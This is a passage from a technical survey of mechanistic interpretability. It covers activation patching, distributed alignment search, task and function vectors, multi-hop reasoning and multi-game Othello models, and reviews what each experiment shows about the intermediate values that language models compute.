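They use the same copying network. Everyone agrees that (0, 0, 1), the direction of h_3, is a sensible place to find x. But it also has a part that the output weights (0, 2, 1) ignore:

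(0, 0, 1) = (0, −0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2)

The first vector on the right has no effect, since 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Wu and colleagues calculate that a patch from x = 5 to x = 1 with only the second vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the good direction.

The figure of 1.8 comes from using the second vector at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues rescale such vectors to length 1 before patching, which gives an output of 5. The readable part of (1, 1, 0) points the same way, so it also gives 5. The reply is therefore right that the test cannot distinguish the two directions in this network, though its own figure does not show this.

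Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in the copying network, where a rotation of the hidden values would let (1, 1, 0) take the role of h_3. In a transformer, an equivalent rotation would have to mix an MLP's neurons with the residual stream that bypasses it. So the disagreement is about whether the boundaries between components matter. If they do, it seems implausible that an MLP holds a copy of the signal that exactly cancels out whenever the model runs normally. Otherwise, the direction is one of several equally valid descriptions of the same computation.

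Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of predictions in a model that gets 91.6% of the prompts right, which they consider a failure to find anything. The score gap can also halve without changing the model's behaviour, as when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to one signal, and that three components with this much influence would reliably change the answer. That is a good reason to take the 46.7% drop in the score gap seriously as an effect, but it does not show that the MLP is part of the normal mechanism, which Makelov and colleagues never claimed.

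In a second experiment, which is easier to criticise, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction that made a larger GPT-2 complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", using a prompt about the Colosseum as the donor. They trained and tested each direction on one pair of facts. As Wu and colleagues point out, this can support only the causal model "give the donor's answer", and the direction would probably fail on any other pair.

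The two groups' measurements largely agree. When Wu and colleagues searched for the name signal themselves, they got 70% accuracy in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. The combined output of the layer-8 attention heads, which write the signal, reached 48%, but each head alone scored 0%, and the two most important heads together stayed below 20%. An interface can evidently be a single direction in the residual stream even when many heads contribute to it.

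### When the map can be any function

DAS allows only rotations, so it assumes that the model stores its variables along straight directions. The definition of a causal abstraction does not require this. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map from activations to variables can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild conditions, for any network and any algorithm for the task, some map will match them. A match is then no evidence that the network uses that algorithm.

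The theorem has five conditions. The inputs must be countable, as strings of text are. Every layer must give different inputs different activations. Every possible answer must be reachable from some state of each layer. The network must solve the task and have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

Roughly, the proof works because activations that differ for every input still identify the input. A flexible enough map can therefore compute the value the algorithm would have at this point and put it in the chosen coordinates. After the swap, the inverse map can output any activations from which the remaining layers happen to produce the required answer, so the map carries out the whole algorithm.

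The theorem does not apply to the network with nine rule neurons, because the inputs (0, 0) and (4, 5) produce the same hidden state and no map can recover different sums from it. This exception does not extend to large transformers. Sutter and colleagues prove that, if one ignores rounding, a transformer with random initial weights almost surely gives different inputs different hidden states.

Their experiments show that gradient descent can find such maps. In the task with two pairs of objects, a nonlinear map matched the causal model almost perfectly at every layer, so the drop in the third layer disappeared. With the most complex maps, even an untrained network scored over 80%.

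The researchers then tested Pythia language models on a task that requires choosing between two names. Their causal model has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Nonlinear maps aligned this algorithm with untrained models of every size with 100% accuracy. They also aligned it, less accurately, with fully trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learn the task. The 410-million-parameter model begins to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% throughout training. The score for rotations rose roughly as the model got better at the task.

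This last result makes rotations look more trustworthy. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. They also found that rotations sometimes scored higher than the model, so a rotation may also learn part of the task. The theorem's result is also harder to achieve in practice. One causal model, which copies the first object into its intermediate variable, stayed near 50% with every map they trained, probably because the nonlinear map was too small.

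Testing on new data can reveal that a map has memorised its examples, if the data are different enough. The nonlinear maps worked on new prompts that used familiar names, but failed when the test names had not appeared in training. New data would not have exposed the false direction in GPT-2's MLP, because Makelov and colleagues had already tested it with new names, objects, places and sentence patterns. Detecting that failure requires a separate check that compares the direction with the readable part.

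With interventions, as with probes, the researcher therefore has to decide in advance what counts as a simple way of storing the value.

### A quotient that the output positions do not read

Another way to limit the experimenter's freedom is to patch an existing connection in the model, without training a map. Darade and Thorat did this for the models that find one digit of N in base B, and the result contradicted what their probes had suggested.

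The probes found the steps of the textbook method in a plausible order. At the token for D, they read B^D perfectly at layer 0 and the quotient best at layer 2. The final digit became readable late, at the output positions, with an R² of 0.94 at layer 9. This order is consistent with the model computing the quotient at the D token and sending it to the output positions, which then compute the remainder.

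The experiment tests what the output positions receive from the D token. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from every earlier position, then collects values from the positions whose keys match best. Darade and Thorat replaced the D token's keys and values with those from a donor run, but only for the output positions. They left everything else at the D token unchanged.

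Suppose the question has N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1. The quotient is about 15.9 and the answer is 15. A donor with N = 300 and the same base and position has a quotient of 18.75 and an answer of 2. If the output positions read the quotient from the D token, the patch should move the answer towards 2.

This did not happen in the patching experiment described earlier. Only donors with a different D changed the answer, and they changed it to their own answer 99.84% of the time. Along this route, the answer depends on the requested digit position and not on the quotient.

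The timing fits this conclusion. Blocking the route in layers 0 and 1 cut accuracy to 73%, and also blocking it in layer 2 cut accuracy to 56%. Blocking it in layers 4 to 9 left accuracy at 99.75%, although the quotient is still readable there. The output positions mostly read the D token early, through layer 1's heads, which take layer 0's output as input. But no single layer carries everything. Patching layer 1 alone produced the donor's answer 68% of the time on average, with a range of 43% to 81% across three training runs.

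A search for the connections that matter most found that N, B and D reach the output positions by largely separate routes. Of 18 connections between token positions, 17 appeared in all three runs. The three numbers seem to come together only at the output positions. Darade and Thorat did not work out what happens there, and the models may well compute a quotient at those positions. Their result rules out one route for computing the quotient, but it does not rule out the textbook method as a whole.

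The quotient is readable at the D token even though it doesn't appear to be needed there. Darade and Thorat suggest that it is a by-product. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a calculation that is useful at the output positions will also run elsewhere on whatever information is available. Rofin and colleagues measured a similar effect in Othello, where the shared part of the gradient helped the model represent squares that were irrelevant to the next move.

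### A pointer that later layers follow

In the digit models, interventions ruled out a plausible intermediate value. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) uses interventions to support a less obvious one. The paper studies how Llama-3-70B-Instruct answers questions about what characters in a story believe. In a typical story, Bob fills one container with beer, then Carla fills another with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. When asked what Carla believes her container holds, the model answers "coffee".

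Prakash and colleagues propose that the model retrieves a label for the drink before it retrieves the word "coffee". The simplest mechanism would instead copy the word straight to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. In their account, the model labels each character, container and drink as first or second in the story. At each drink's token, it stores the labels of the matching character and container. When the model processes the question, it collects the labels for Carla and her container at the last token. Attention heads use these labels to find the matching drink and retrieve only that drink's own label, "second". A later attention step uses this label to find the second drink and fetch the word.

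The researchers call each of these steps a lookback. The label at the later token is a pointer, the matching label at the earlier token is an address, and the information stored beside the address is the payload.

To test this, they used a donor story with different drinks and with the characters and containers in the opposite order. The answer to the donor story is "tea", its first drink. They copied the residual stream at the last token from the donor run into the original run, one layer at a time. If the copied vector already holds the drink, the model should output "tea". If it holds only a pointer to the first drink, the model should use that pointer in the original story and output "beer", which is not the answer in either run.

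Patches between layers 34 and 52 consistently gave "beer", and patches after layer 56 gave "tea" in all 80 cases. The model seems to follow the pointer between layers 52 and 56.

The answer "beer" is hard to explain in any other way, because a patch that only imported the donor's answer would have produced "tea", and a patch with no effect would have left "coffee". The effect does not depend on a trained direction or map, since it appeared when the researchers replaced the whole vector as well as when they used a trained method to pick out a smaller subspace. The donor's drinks had no influence on the answer in layers 34 to 52, so the pointer passes a limited version of the bypass test. The pointer is not a complete summary of the story, because the later layers still have to fetch the word from the drink's token.

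Prakash and colleagues then traced the pointer back to its origins.

| Vectors patched | Layers with the predicted effect | New answer | Information located there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | After 56 | Tea | The drink itself |
| Last token | 34–52 | Beer | Pointer to the first drink |
| Both drink tokens | 33–38 | Beer | Addresses and the drinks' own labels |
| Character and container tokens, drink tokens held fixed | 20–34 | Beer | Original labels |

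For the drink tokens, the donor was the same story with its two sentences in reverse order. The researchers replaced the vectors for "beer" and "coffee" with the donor's vectors for the same words, which came from different positions in the story. The model then chose the other drink.

If the labels at the character and container tokens are the source of both the pointer and the address, changing those labels should change both copies together. The copies would still match, so the answer should stay the same. In the experiment, the answer switched only when the researchers also held the drink tokens fixed, so that the addresses kept their old labels.

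A similar mismatch can make an ordinary patching experiment miss a value. Some stories contained a sentence saying that one character could observe the other, which changes what the first one knows. Patching this sentence affected the answer in layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer tokens affected it after layer 31. In between, only patching both places at once worked, presumably because the pointer and the address then matched again. Someone who tested one place at a time would have concluded that the model had stopped using the information for about seven layers.

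The evidence covers a narrow range of behaviour. The main experiments each used 80 short stories from a fixed template, all of which the model had already answered correctly. Because the stories have two characters and two drinks, the experiments also cannot establish exactly what the model retrieves when one character observes another. Prakash and colleagues found signs of the same mechanism in a second set of stories, and ran the experiments on a smaller Qwen model and a Llama model with 405 billion parameters.

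## Does computing a value end before using it begins?

In the stories about Bob and Carla, the last token held a pointer to the correct drink many layers before the model used it. But in Othello-GPT, some components use the model's representation of the board while others are still correcting it.

A component in a transformer can read only what earlier components have written. But other components can start to depend on a value before it is complete, and the depth at which it is complete and ready for use can vary between inputs. Good behaviours to check in language models are answering questions that require two facts and picking up a task from examples in the prompt.

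### Two facts in a row

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model needs two facts, that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and that Yoko Ono was his spouse. Lennon is the bridge entity, the intermediate answer that the prompt leaves out. On the staged account, early layers compute the bridge entity at the token "Imagine", attention heads in the middle layers carry it to the last token, and later layers look up the spouse there.

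In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tested this account on six language models with about 7 to 70 billion parameters. They built 82,020 two-step queries from the Wikidata database. For each model, they discarded the queries it could answer with part of the first step missing, because a model that completes "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono" may just associate the song with her.

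The researchers used a method called Patchscopes to find out which entity a vector encodes. They ran the model on a second prompt, a list of names with short descriptions that ends in a placeholder "x", and replaced the vector for "x" with the one they were testing. The model then continued the text. If it named John Lennon, they counted the vector as encoding Lennon. They tried inserting the vector at every layer and sampled three continuations each time, and a single success was enough to count.

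The table gives the average layer at which each entity first became readable, for queries that the models answered correctly.

| Model | Layers in model | Bridge entity at "Imagine" | Bridge entity at last token | Answer at last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 15.3 | 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 18.2 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 14.3 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 35.2 | 30.7 |
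| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 11.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 12.2 | 13.5 |

In all six models, the bridge entity was readable at the end of the first step several layers before the answer was readable at the last token. At the last token, however, the answer became readable before the bridge entity on average in three of the six models. This is some evidence against the staged account but doesn't refute it. The averages cover different sets of queries, because Patchscopes found the bridge entity at the last token in only 34–75% of queries. A head could also copy information about Lennon from the earlier token without his name becoming readable at the last one.

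If the second lookup happens late, the fact it needs must be available in late layers. This could explain why a model can store both facts and still fail to combine them. The layers that store the second fact may already have run by the time the model has computed the bridge entity. Biran and colleagues tested this idea with back-patching. They saved a vector from a later layer, put it into the same position at an earlier layer, and reran the prompt from there, which gave the model extra layers to complete the second lookup.

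Back-patching corrected between 32% and 66% of the failed queries, depending on the model and the token. But a query counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 pairs of a later and an earlier layer. The figures are therefore an upper bound on what any fixed choice of layers could achieve. The timing evidence is also mixed, since the bridge entity appeared later in failed queries than in successful ones in four models but slightly earlier in the other two.

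Stronger evidence for the staged account comes from changing the bridge entity. In *CaKE*, Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) used prompts such as "The official currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located is". At the last token, they replaced the representation of France with that of China, which should change the answer to "renminbi". The answer changed as predicted in 85% of cases in Llama 3 8B and 97% in Qwen2.5 7B. Replacing the second relation, so that the model should give France's capital instead of its currency, worked in only about 56% of cases in Llama and 55% in Qwen. The later layers seem to depend on the bridge entity at this position more consistently than on the relation.

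*CaKE* also separates two kinds of failure that back-patching alone had not distinguished. In the first, the model failed a query although it could use the same second fact when a different first step led to it. In Llama, the bridge entity was readable at the last token in 60% of these failures, and back-patching was the better remedy. In the second, the model never used the second fact successfully in any two-step query. The bridge entity was readable at the last token in only 18% of these failures, and on average not until layer 21 of 32. Copying the vector from the end of the first step to the last token usually helped more than back-patching. So a two-step computation can fail because the value never moves from one token to the other, and extra layers at one position are then the wrong remedy.

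### Longer chains in models trained for the purpose

Pretraining data mentions Lennon and Ono together in many paragraphs, so it is hard to tell whether a pretrained model looks up the connection between them or merely associates their names. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, avoided this problem by training a 12-layer GPT-2 from random weights on invented facts.

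Their larger dataset has 500 people in five groups of 100, and 20 relations such as "instructor" and "advisor". Each relation links a person to someone chosen at random in the next group. The researchers trained the model on every individual fact and a sample of questions such as "Who is the instructor of the teacher of Jennifer?", then tested it on questions they had held back. Because the links are random, the model can't infer the answer from anything about Jennifer except the chain of relations.

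The researchers then looked inside a model that had learned to answer four-step questions. Linear probes could identify all four people in the chain at the last token, just before the answer, but did poorly at the other tokens after the starting name. For the intervention, the researchers paired each question with a donor question in which only one person in the chain was different, and copied the donor's vector at the last token into the original run, one layer at a time.

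Suppose the second person differs. If the model has identified that person but hasn't yet looked up the third, the patch makes it apply the next relation to the wrong person, and the probability of the right answer falls. If the model has already looked up the third person, the patch should have little effect. Swapping the first person had its largest effect in layer 1, swapping the second had an effect mainly in layers 2 and 3, and swapping later people had an effect in deeper layers. This pattern closely matches the staged account, but the researchers measured only the fall in the right answer's probability, not whether the model switched to the answer implied by the swapped person.

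Learning to do this took a lot of data. Two-step questions needed no more than 20,000 training questions, three-step questions needed 200,000, and four-step questions needed 2 million (with 1 million, accuracy was only 6.3%). The number of possible questions grows faster, from 40,000 to 800,000 to 16 million, so the model never had to see more than half of them. When the researchers allowed only one relation in each of the first two steps, 20,000 questions were enough for four-step chains. They conclude that the amount of data needed depends on the number of combinations of relations, not on the number of facts in the chain.

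As with captures in Othello-GPT, a transformer needs a separate copy of the lookup in each layer that performs one. This may partly explain why the order of training matters so much. When training started with two-step questions, then added three-step and finally four-step ones, 100,000 four-step questions were enough instead of 2 million. Mixing in the easier questions from the start helped much less.

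Longer chains also need more layers. The scores below are for shallower models on a smaller dataset, with enough training questions for a 12-layer model to succeed.

| Steps in question | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| 3 | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

Yao, Du and colleagues also prove a lower bound on depth, for the case where the attention pattern does not depend on the starting person. The question names the relations before the person, so the model processes them without knowing where the chain begins. Whatever the last four tokens learn about the relations has to arrive through attention. If a model has L layers with H heads each, and each head delivers a vector of d numbers with p bits per number, these tokens receive at most 4LpdH bits. For some sets of relations, the number of different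 k-step chains grows exponentially with k, and telling them apart takes more than k/2 bits. It follows that

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

The bound grows in proportion to k, but it is weak. For the 12-layer model, with d = 768, H = 12 and 16-bit numbers, the denominator is about 1.18 million. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a one-layer solution for chains of realistic length, and the argument for depth depends on the experiments.

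### Answers that appear before the bridge entity

A pretrained model may have many shortcuts to learn, unlike a model trained on random links. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied Patchscopes to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and Llama 3 8B, using questions with up to four steps. On the staged account, the first bridge entity should become readable before the final answer. In Llama, the answer became readable first in 37% of two-step questions, 46% of three-step questions and 70% of four-step questions.

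These percentages cover only the questions for which Patchscopes found both entities. For four-step questions, that was 116 of the 275 that Llama answered correctly. On average, the answer appeared before the first bridge entity only for four-step questions in Llama, at layer 4.2 versus layer 5.6. The bridge entity appeared first for shorter questions in Llama and for questions of every length in GPT-J.

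Another concern, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge, is that vectors from early layers can make the model produce random common names, such as countries and cities, which may match an entity in the question by chance. When they discarded the 90% of outputs least similar to the question, the gap for four-step questions in Llama narrowed to between 0.2 and 0.8 of a layer, depending on the filter. It is hard to draw conclusions from such a small difference.

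In place of fixed stages, they propose that the MLPs in early layers recall many associated facts at once, at several token positions, and that attention in deeper layers then picks out what the question requires. The answer itself may be among the facts recalled early, if the words of the question suggest it directly. In simplified form, leaving out minor routes, the probability of the right answer is

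P(answer) ≈ P(stepwise) × P(answer | stepwise) + P(direct) × P(answer | direct)

where "stepwise" means that the model goes through each bridge entity, and "direct" means that it recalls the answer without them.

To test whether early recall affects the output, Liu and colleagues ran each question a second time with noise added to the subject's name, and copied single activations from the noisy run into the normal one. In GPT-J, disturbing the early layers at the last tokens reduced the probability of the right answer more than disturbing them at the subject did, and the effect grew with the number of steps. In Llama, disturbing the last tokens had much less effect than disturbing the subject. These results weaken the argument somewhat, because the early layers at the last token have little influence in Llama, the model where early answers are clearest. Their influence is strongest in GPT-J,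 where the average order is the normal one.

The staged account explains the entity swaps in *CaKE* better than direct recall does. If a model directly associated the Eiffel Tower with the euro, putting China at the last token should not produce "renminbi" in 85% of cases or more. The staged account also explains why the models trained on invented facts needed more layers for longer chains. Direct recall better explains some other findings. In earlier work cited by Liu and colleagues, for example, models still answered certain multi-step questions after researchers had removed the first fact. Back-patching fits both accounts, because a vector from a later layer could either give a lookup more layers to run in or supply an early hint of the answer.

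Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of questions. Biran and colleagues removed queries that a model could answer from part of the wording, and *CaKE* applied the same filter. Liu and colleagues chose questions for which the model answered both the full question and each of its steps correctly, which does not exclude questions the model can answer by association. A model could easily use both routes, as the small network did when it added two digits and also checked nine separate rules. The bridge entity would then fail the bypass test on questions with a strong association between subject and answer.

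### A task in a single vector

Given the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a language model continues with "Yellow". It has worked out from two examples that it should name a colour, a capacity known as in-context learning. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that this happens in two parts. If S stands for the examples and x for the query, the model computes

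output = f(x; θ), where θ = A(S)

The first part, A, compresses the examples into a task vector θ. The second part, f, uses θ to apply the task to the query, without using the examples directly. They tested this proposed interface as follows.

1. Write a prompt with the examples and a dummy query, such as "Plum →".
2. Run the model and save the vector at the final arrow after layer L. This is θ.
3. Write a second prompt with only the real query, "Corn →".
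4. Run the model on this prompt, replace the vector at the arrow with θ at layer L, and let the remaining layers finish.

The dummy query keeps the answer for corn out of θ, and omitting the examples from the second prompt prevents the later layers from attending to them. Across 18 tasks and seven models, the procedure kept about 80–90% of the accuracy that the models reached with examples in the prompt, while the query alone gave 10–20%. The best L was an intermediate layer in every model.

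A second experiment left the examples in place and injected a vector for a different task. When the examples turned verbs into the past tense and the vector was for the "-ing" form, Llama produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. When the examples gave the next letter of the alphabet and the vector was for a capital letter, Llama produced the capital letter 77% of the time. So for these tasks, θ comes close to passing both the intervention test and the bypass test.

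Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, first looked for the attention heads that write the vector. They averaged each head's output at the last token over many prompts for the same task. Then they ran the model on prompts with shuffled answers, from which it could not infer the task, and replaced one head's output at a time with its average from the unshuffled prompts. The heads that did most to restore the right answer, 10 of the 448 in GPT-J, were mostly in the early-middle layers and attended to the answers in the examples. The function vector is the sum of these heads' average outputs.

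The researchers added the vector to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the model. With no examples given, this raised accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B. They counted only queries that the model could answer when given ten examples. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. With the function vector for opposites, GPT-J completed "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" with the opposite of the given word 68% of the time, compared with 0.3% without it.

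Adding the vector in late layers had almost no effect. This is consistent with the first half of the model identifying the task and the second half carrying it out.

### One token, just before the answer

Work since 2025 has complicated this picture, starting with where the vector exists. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) repeated the extraction on Gemma 3 models at every formatting token in the prompt (the letters and colons that introduce each question and answer, and the line breaks). On most tasks, the vector from the colon just before an answer made the model perform the task in another prompt, while vectors from the other tokens restored almost no performance.

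Yet a linear probe could identify the task almost perfectly from any of these tokens after one full example in the prompt. Information about the task is present at nearly every token, but later layers can use it only where an answer is due. It appears in usable form before each answer but not at the tokens in between, so the model apparently doesn't compute the task once and keep it.

Longer outputs showed the same pattern. When the examples demonstrated several different tasks in a row, such as giving the opposite of one word and then translating another, the vector from the colon carried only the first task. Information about each later task formed at the comma before its answer, though patching the commas alone did not fully restore those tasks either. On two tasks that required counting, such as counting the fruits in a list of words, the vector recovered less than half of the accuracy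 that the examples themselves gave, even with 32 examples.

The front half has an internal order of its own. According to earlier work that Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) summarise in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, lower layers first add information from earlier examples to the representation of each later one, and middle layers then combine the examples into one vector. Wang and colleagues measured the combining step in Gemma 2 2B and other models. They blocked attention so that the last token could see only the query and example i, and called the resulting function vector v_i. The function vector for the full prompt was close to a weighted sum

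v ≈ w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + … + w_n v_n

with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925. Injecting this sum recovered most of the full vector's effect.

The exchange of information among the examples mainly changes how much attention each one receives. If the task is to capitalise words, the example "Paris → Paris" is ambiguous because it also fits plain copying, while "dog → Dog" fits only capitalisation. When the examples could influence one another, the heads that write the function vector attended more to unambiguous examples such as "dog → Dog", and the resulting vectors worked better. These heads therefore depend on an earlier comparison of the examples, which is itself an intermediate result.

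### Tasks that do not fit

One extracted vector does not seem to be enough for some tasks. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that a task vector acts like a single example made from a weighted mixture of the real ones. They derive this for simplified transformers with linear attention that learn regression problems.

In that setting, the model uses its examples to estimate a matrix W that turns inputs into outputs. One example yields a matrix of rank one, which turns every input into a multiple of the same vector. Suppose the task is to swap x and y, so that Wx = y and Wy = x. Both x and y must then be multiples of that vector, so y = ax for some number a. Applying W twice multiplies x by a² and must give x back, so a² = 1. A rank-one matrix can therefore swap x and y only if y = x or y = −x.

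The theory predicts that a task vector should handle a mapping in either direction alone but fail when the model has to choose the direction based on the input. Dong and colleagues tested this on Llama 7B with ten examples.

| Task | One way: examples / vector | Other way: examples / vector | Both at once: examples / vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-case and upper-case letters | 1.00 / 0.91 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.55 |
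| Present tense and "-ing" form | 0.99 / 0.95 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 0.80 / 0.41 |
| English and Spanish | 0.92 / 0.88 | 0.89 / 0.75 | 0.64 / 0.43 |

With letters, the vector gave the right letter but often in the wrong case. The two exceptions were copying and finding opposites, which the researchers match to y = x and y = −x. Treating "happy" as the negative of "sad" is a loose analogy, since real word vectors don't cancel like that. The examples themselves also worked less well on two of the three combined tasks. But the result for letters is hard to dismiss, because the model never got the case wrong with the examples in the prompt. It must therefore pass on something that the vector at the final arrow lacks, so the extracted vector fails the bypass test for this task.

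### Vectors that work at many depths

The failure of task vectors in late layers had been a good reason to place a boundary somewhere in the middle of the model, but Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) dispute that reason in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*. They trained a vector instead of taking one from a run with examples. They added an arbitrary vector to the residual stream of a prompt without examples, then used gradient descent to adjust it to make the right answers as probable as possible.

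At the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the trained vectors reached an average accuracy of 83% on seven tasks, compared with about 38% for task vectors and 37% for function vectors. When the researchers added vectors at the fourth token of the prompt instead of the last, the trained ones reached 78% and the extracted ones less than 3%. The trained vectors' accuracy fell with depth, but even in late layers it stayed well above that of the extracted vectors. Yang and colleagues conclude that there is no critical depth beyond which a model cannot use a task vector.

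However, trained vectors do different things at different depths. When the researchers converted them directly into words, late vectors gave words related to the task, such as its possible answers, while early ones gave unrelated words. The researchers then fitted a linear map from the injected vector to the change it caused in the final layer. The map mostly rotated early vectors towards the directions of the answer words, and mostly changed the length of late ones. A vector trained on one reasoning dataset helped somewhat on another with the same two answers, "true" and "false", but barely helped on other datasets.

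A late vector can thus raise the scores of the permitted answers and leave the choice among them to what the model has already computed about the query. This makes the task easier, but it doesn't show that the model normally receives its task there. Makelov and colleagues raised the same problem with trained directions in GPT-2, since optimisation finds whatever produces the right output. The trained vectors show where later layers can respond to a task, while the extracted ones are better evidence of where the model passes it on. Training might also get around the limit that Dong and colleagues found, but the only two-way mapping among the seven tasks was finding opposites, one of the two exceptions that extracted vectors could already handle.

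### A layer, a token position, or neither

If models generally computed values in earlier layers and used them in later ones, the later layers should do recognisably different work. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) studied this in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* with models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2 families. Layers in the second half changed the residual stream much less than layers in the first half, with a sharp transition between them, and skipping a later layer disrupted subsequent computation and the output less. They found no sign that the models used more layers to combine results when a question had more steps. When they fitted linear maps between a shallow and a deep model, layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the deeper model spread the same computation over more layers.

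They conclude that later layers mostly make finer adjustments to the output. The rotation and scaling that Yang and colleagues observed fit this description. The contrast with the small GPT-2 also fits, in a way. That model did need more layers for longer chains, because it had learned only chains of random facts and had no associations to use instead.

But an average over all layers and tokens can hide a few very important steps. Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers, followed the pointer to Bob's or Carla's drink between layers 52 and 56, well into its second half. This step fetched a word from another part of the story, which is more than adjusting an answer the model already had.

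So no single layer can serve as the boundary. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity is readable at the end of the first step by about layer 9, while the last token may not yet encode it. A cut at layer 12 would fall after the first lookup at one token and before the second lookup at another. A token position is not enough either. The GPT-2 trained on invented facts found all four people in turn at the last token, so each lookup passed its result to the next between layers at the same position. Locating a task vector requires both a layer and a position, since task vectors form in the middle layers at the token before an answer.

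These experiments can locate a set of attention heads or layers that carries a particular value from where the model computes it to where the model uses it. This route differs between behaviours, and a model may have a second route that doesn't involve the value. To study the computation and the use separately, a researcher has to specify the value, the tokens and the layers, and then check that the model doesn't produce the behaviour without using that value.

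## Do different computations read the same intermediate value?

Isolating an intermediate value saves an analyst little work if only one component writes it and only one reads it. Splitting that single path from input to output leaves two circuits to explain instead of one. In the earlier example, 7 modular circuits could replace 12 end-to-end ones because several computations shared one value in one format.

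Two computations share a value when both read it. They can also use the same component, and so the same weights, without sharing any values. For example, an attention head might copy names in one task and colours in another. Finding the same heads in two circuits is therefore evidence of shared components. To show that the circuits also share a value, a researcher has to change that value and check that each computation responds as predicted.

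### One board format for two games

The original Othello-GPT learned a single game. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained transformers of the same size on pairs of games, to find out whether a model keeps a separate board for each. The training data for each pair was 40 million games, half from each of two of these variants:

- Classic is standard Othello.
- NoMidFlip has the same legal-move rule, but a move flips only the two outermost discs of an enclosed line.
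- DelFlank starts with the discs spread out and lets players move next to any of their own discs. Enclosed discs disappear from the board.
- Iago is standard Othello with scrambled tokens, so the token for one square in Classic stands for another square in Iago.

All the models predicted moves almost as well as possible, scoring above 0.98 on a scale where 0 is uniform guessing and 1 is a perfect match to the ideal probabilities.

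Chawla and colleagues then trained linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" separately on each game within a mixed model, and compared the probes' directions. They also looked for the rotation that best aligned one game's directions with the other's.

| Probes compared | Cosine similarity | Similarity after rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Classic and NoMidFlip | about 0.95 in early and late layers | slightly higher |
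| Classic and DelFlank | about 0.67 | above 0.90 in most layers |
| Classic and Iago | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Random controls | 0.03 | 0.68 |

The control score of 0.68 is high because a rotation can make even unrelated directions look fairly similar. In 512 dimensions, a rotation has 130,816 adjustable numbers, more than the 98,304 in a probe. Iago's score of 0.98 is well above what this flexibility explains.

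To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers edited squares on one game's board with the other game's probe. This changed the predicted moves nearly as well as the game's own probe did. For NoMidFlip, the result almost follows from the cosine similarity of 0.95. The DelFlank result is more informative because, at a similarity of 0.67, only two-thirds of the vector's length lies along the matching direction. However, the researchers added the vector at all eight layers. They acknowledge that this may be stronger than necessary, and a strong intervention can work even when the direction is a poor match.

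For Iago, they estimated one rotation from matching pairs of Classic and Iago activations, pooled over all layers and positions. They then ran new Classic games through the model, rotated the residual stream at one layer, and scored the predictions against the corresponding Iago moves. Rotating at any of the first seven layers gave nearly perfect predictions. Without the rotation, the score was −2.9, far worse than guessing. Rotating after the eighth layer worked only near the start of a game, because no layers were left to process the rotated vector.

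An analyst who understands the Classic board can therefore translate it into the Iago board with one rotation. But within the model, a neuron whose input weights match the Classic direction for "C3 is mine" gets almost no input from the Iago direction for the same fact, so a component that serves both games has to learn both directions.

### Choosing which rules apply

In Classic and NoMidFlip, the same moves can be legal throughout and still lead to different boards. The best prediction is then a mixture:

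P(x) = P(Classic) × [x legal in Classic] / n_C + P(NoMidFlip) × [x legal in NoMidFlip] / n_N

The bracket is 1 if the move is legal and 0 if not, n_C and n_N are the numbers of legal moves in each game, and the two game probabilities depend on the moves so far. Suppose the games are equally likely, with 10 legal moves in Classic and 8 in NoMidFlip. A move legal in both should get a probability of 0.05 + 0.0625 = 0.1125, and a move legal only in Classic should get 0.05.

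The model can do this without two complete boards. Chawla and colleagues found that the more often the two games left a square in different states, the more the directions for that square differed between the games. By the last layer, how often the states differed explained 95% of the variation in how much the directions differed. The directions for "empty" were nearly identical, because a filled square stays filled in both games.

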